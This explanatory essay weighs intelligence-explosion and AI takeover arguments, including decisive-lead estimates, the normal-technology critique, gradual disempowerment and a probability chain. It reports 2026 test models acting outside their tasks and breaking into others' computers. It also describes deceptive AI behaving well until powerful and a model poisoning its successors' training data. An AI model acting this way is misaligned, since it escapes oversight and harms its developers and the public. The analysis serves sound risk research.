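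During tests in 2026, models from several leading companies acted outside their assigned tasks, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computers. These incidents show that current training does not reliably keep capable models within limits, and that containment can fail even at the most experienced companies. They do not establish that the models had a lasting aim of gaining power, or that they could have kept power once people tried to stop them. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that most such incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm.

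### How far ahead is far enough?

A common objection is that no project would get a decisive lead, because competitors would copy the leader's advances and could also unite against the leader. Hanson makes a similar point about copying. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) summarises the objection before arguing against it.

History offers some support for both sides. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one reader pointed out that a few hundred Spaniards conquered a large empire in Mexico and another in Peru. Others replied that the Spaniards owed much of their success to disease and huge numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find human allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war.

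The same discussion included an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano, who in 2026 warned of a takeover within a year, noted that even this increase would give the team only a modest share of world output. He thought governments were more likely to seize such a company's assets than the reverse. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast progress could produce a decisive lead, especially if it took the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

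To see why speed matters, suppose a rival follows the same course as the leader, four months behind. At today's pace, software efficiency doubles about every 4.5 months.

| Pace of progress | Four-month lead, in months of today's progress | Leader's advantage in software efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 4 | 1.9 times |
| Twice today's | 8 | 3.4 times |
| Ten times today's | 40 | 470 times |

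A lead that hardly matters now could therefore become enormous during an intelligence explosion. A rival might catch up by copying or stealing the leader's methods, though that would be harder if the leader kept its best models for internal use. A company with far better software would still have to turn it into power over factories, armies and governments.

### Three routes to harm

Chan and colleagues describe three ways an explosion could do great harm, and only some versions of them involve an AI taking over.

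Rapid improvement could lead to catastrophe if dangers arrive faster than society can adapt. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. The imbalance may be smaller in cybersecurity because attack and defence are both mostly digital, but organisations still take time to install fixes.

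People could also lose oversight of AI development. As they do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. They could ask AI systems to check one another, but nobody yet knows how to make that reliable. A model with harmful aims could also "poison" its successors, for example by tampering with their training data. A self-improvement loop could then pass a flaw from one generation to the next without any model editing its own weights.

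The last danger is that an intelligence explosion could destroy the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another. A country might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent this. Within a country, anyone who seizes power normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI systems did those jobs, a small group could seize power with far less support. Perfectly obedient AI would make this danger worse, so solving the problem of AI's goals would not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

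### The gap between capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this account in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to keep getting more capable, but they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They think people can let AI become very capable and still limit how much power it gets.

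They also expect AI to change the world slowly, over decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours involved it.

Learning from the real world is slow too. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars collect better data, but their development took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. In a follow-up on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. They argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving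 its own design.

This is a strong reason to doubt that an explosion inside a few data centres would transform the whole economy within months, but it offers less protection against deliberate harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. An AI acting against its developers would not have to wait either. AI companies have also been much quicker than factory owners to reorganise their work around the new technology, so these delays offer the least protection where an explosion would begin.

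Besides relying on delay, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest controlling AI with methods from other kinds of engineering, such as giving each system access only to what it needs, monitoring its behaviour and stopping it automatically when it crosses a limit. Software developers can also use AI to find and fix flaws in their own programs before attackers find them, and researchers can use it to detect deception by other AI systems.

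Cybersecurity has a precedent for this. Automated tools have been far better than unaided people at finding certain software flaws for years, and they came to be used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect the next transition to be smooth, since many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly protected. They want governments to strengthen those defences because restricting the best models would gain a few months at most before similar ones became widely available. But during an intelligence explosion, a few months could bring as much progress as several years at today's pace.

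Narayanan and Kapoor answer the paper-clip story by arguing that an AI has to earn trust gradually. If a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the clips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it control of anything important. A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard detecting such deception as an engineering problem. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero.

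AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that control is sufficient without alignment and that society can give speculative risks a lower priority. The argument that trust can be built gradually also depends on having time. If a company replaced its research model every few weeks, it would have little time to learn whether each one was reliable in minor jobs, and it might lose its lead by waiting.

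### Catastrophe without an explosion, and the reverse

Even slow progress in AI could end badly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve human interests largely because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy, and labour has received about 60 percent of national output for over a century. Even brutal regimes have depended on human labour, and those that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed.

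AI could end this dependence without any system seeking power. The process might go as follows:

1. AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, so companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't.
2. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and people have less influence as workers and customers.
3. Governments collect most of their taxes from AI profits and have less reason to listen to citizens.
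4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes the process harder to reverse.
5. AI activities outbid people for land and energy. In the worst case, people cannot afford basic necessities even though the economy is booming.

Voters could demand a share of the profits, and would have good reason to do so early, while governments still need them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution could keep people rich for a time, but argue that people would still be losing influence over how the economy uses its resources. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

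Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about competition because they think badly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be profitable. Waymo, the most careful maker of self-driving cars, did best, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. But they acknowledge that markets worked less well for social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm. A gradual loss of human influence would probably be even harder to trace to one company.

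*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They require AI to overtake people in most of the work that gives people influence, though not through a sudden jump. An intelligence explosion would make this happen sooner. If it takes decades, gradual disempowerment may still be a serious danger, but it would not support the claim that catastrophe is near.

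An explosion could also happen without a catastrophe. Chan and colleagues note that AI might become superhuman at mathematics or cybersecurity long before it was superhuman at everything, which would give society more time to respond. New technologies would still need experiments, materials and regulatory approval. Advances might spread quickly enough to stop anyone from becoming dominant, and some could help defenders more than attackers. AI might also run out of ways to improve before it became powerful enough to escape human control.

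### A chain of probabilities

Giving each step a probability is one way to see how these arguments fit together. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such probabilities to set policy, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. The numbers below are invented to show how a change in one belief affects the conclusion, so the result is not a forecast.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones happen | Chance |
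|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all AI research within a few years | 60% |
| Progress then compounds into an explosion | 40% |
| One system gains a decisive lead | 50% |
| Its goals are harmful and nobody corrects them in time | 50% |
| All four | 6% |

If better safety research cut the last figure from 50 to 10 percent, the total would fall from 6 to 1.2 percent. Cutting any other figure to a fifth of its value would have the same effect. Both calculations assume that the other figures stay the same, but they would often change too.

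Suppose an explosion is equally likely to take 3 months or 21 months. A decisive lead is more likely in the fast case, say 70 percent compared with 30 percent in the slow case. Suppose also that the leading system's goals start out harmful, and that each attempt to correct them takes 3 months and has a 20 percent chance of success. The fast explosion leaves time for one attempt, which has an 80 percent chance of failing. The slow one leaves time for seven, and the chance that they all fail is 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent.

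| | Fast explosion | Slow explosion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive lead | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| No correction in time | 80% | 21% | 50% |
| Both | 56% | 6% | 31% |

The chance of both problems occurring is 31 percent, not the 25 percent found by multiplying the two averages, because a fast explosion makes both more likely. If a system has gained a decisive lead, the explosion was probably fast, so the chance that nobody corrected its goals in time is 62 percent rather than 50. Using that figure in the first table raises the total from 6 to 7.5 percent. The total would be 13 percent if every explosion were fast and 1.5 percent if every one were slow.

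Beliefs about the earlier steps affect beliefs about the later ones. In July 2025, Brookings argued that there was "plenty of time" to solve the problem of AI's goals, because AI agents were nowhere near doing research as well as even an ordinary human technician. Thirteen months later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. Anyone who had accepted the Brookings argument should have raised their estimate for the first step and become less confident that people would have time to correct mistakes.

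AI could also make correction faster. If each attempt took one-seventh as long in the fast explosion, people could make seven attempts in either case, and the total would fall to about 2.5 percent. AI might well speed up the search for flaws in a model, but it is less likely to speed up the parts that depend on people, such as understanding the results, agreeing to delay a valuable product or negotiating with a rival country.

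The chain also leaves out catastrophes that do not involve an explosion. With these figures, the chance of no explosion within a few years is 76 percent. If 5 percent of those cases eventually ended in gradual disempowerment or some other AI catastrophe, the total risk would rise by 3.8 percentage points to about 11 percent, with a third of it from futures in which the sceptics were right about runaway self-improvement.
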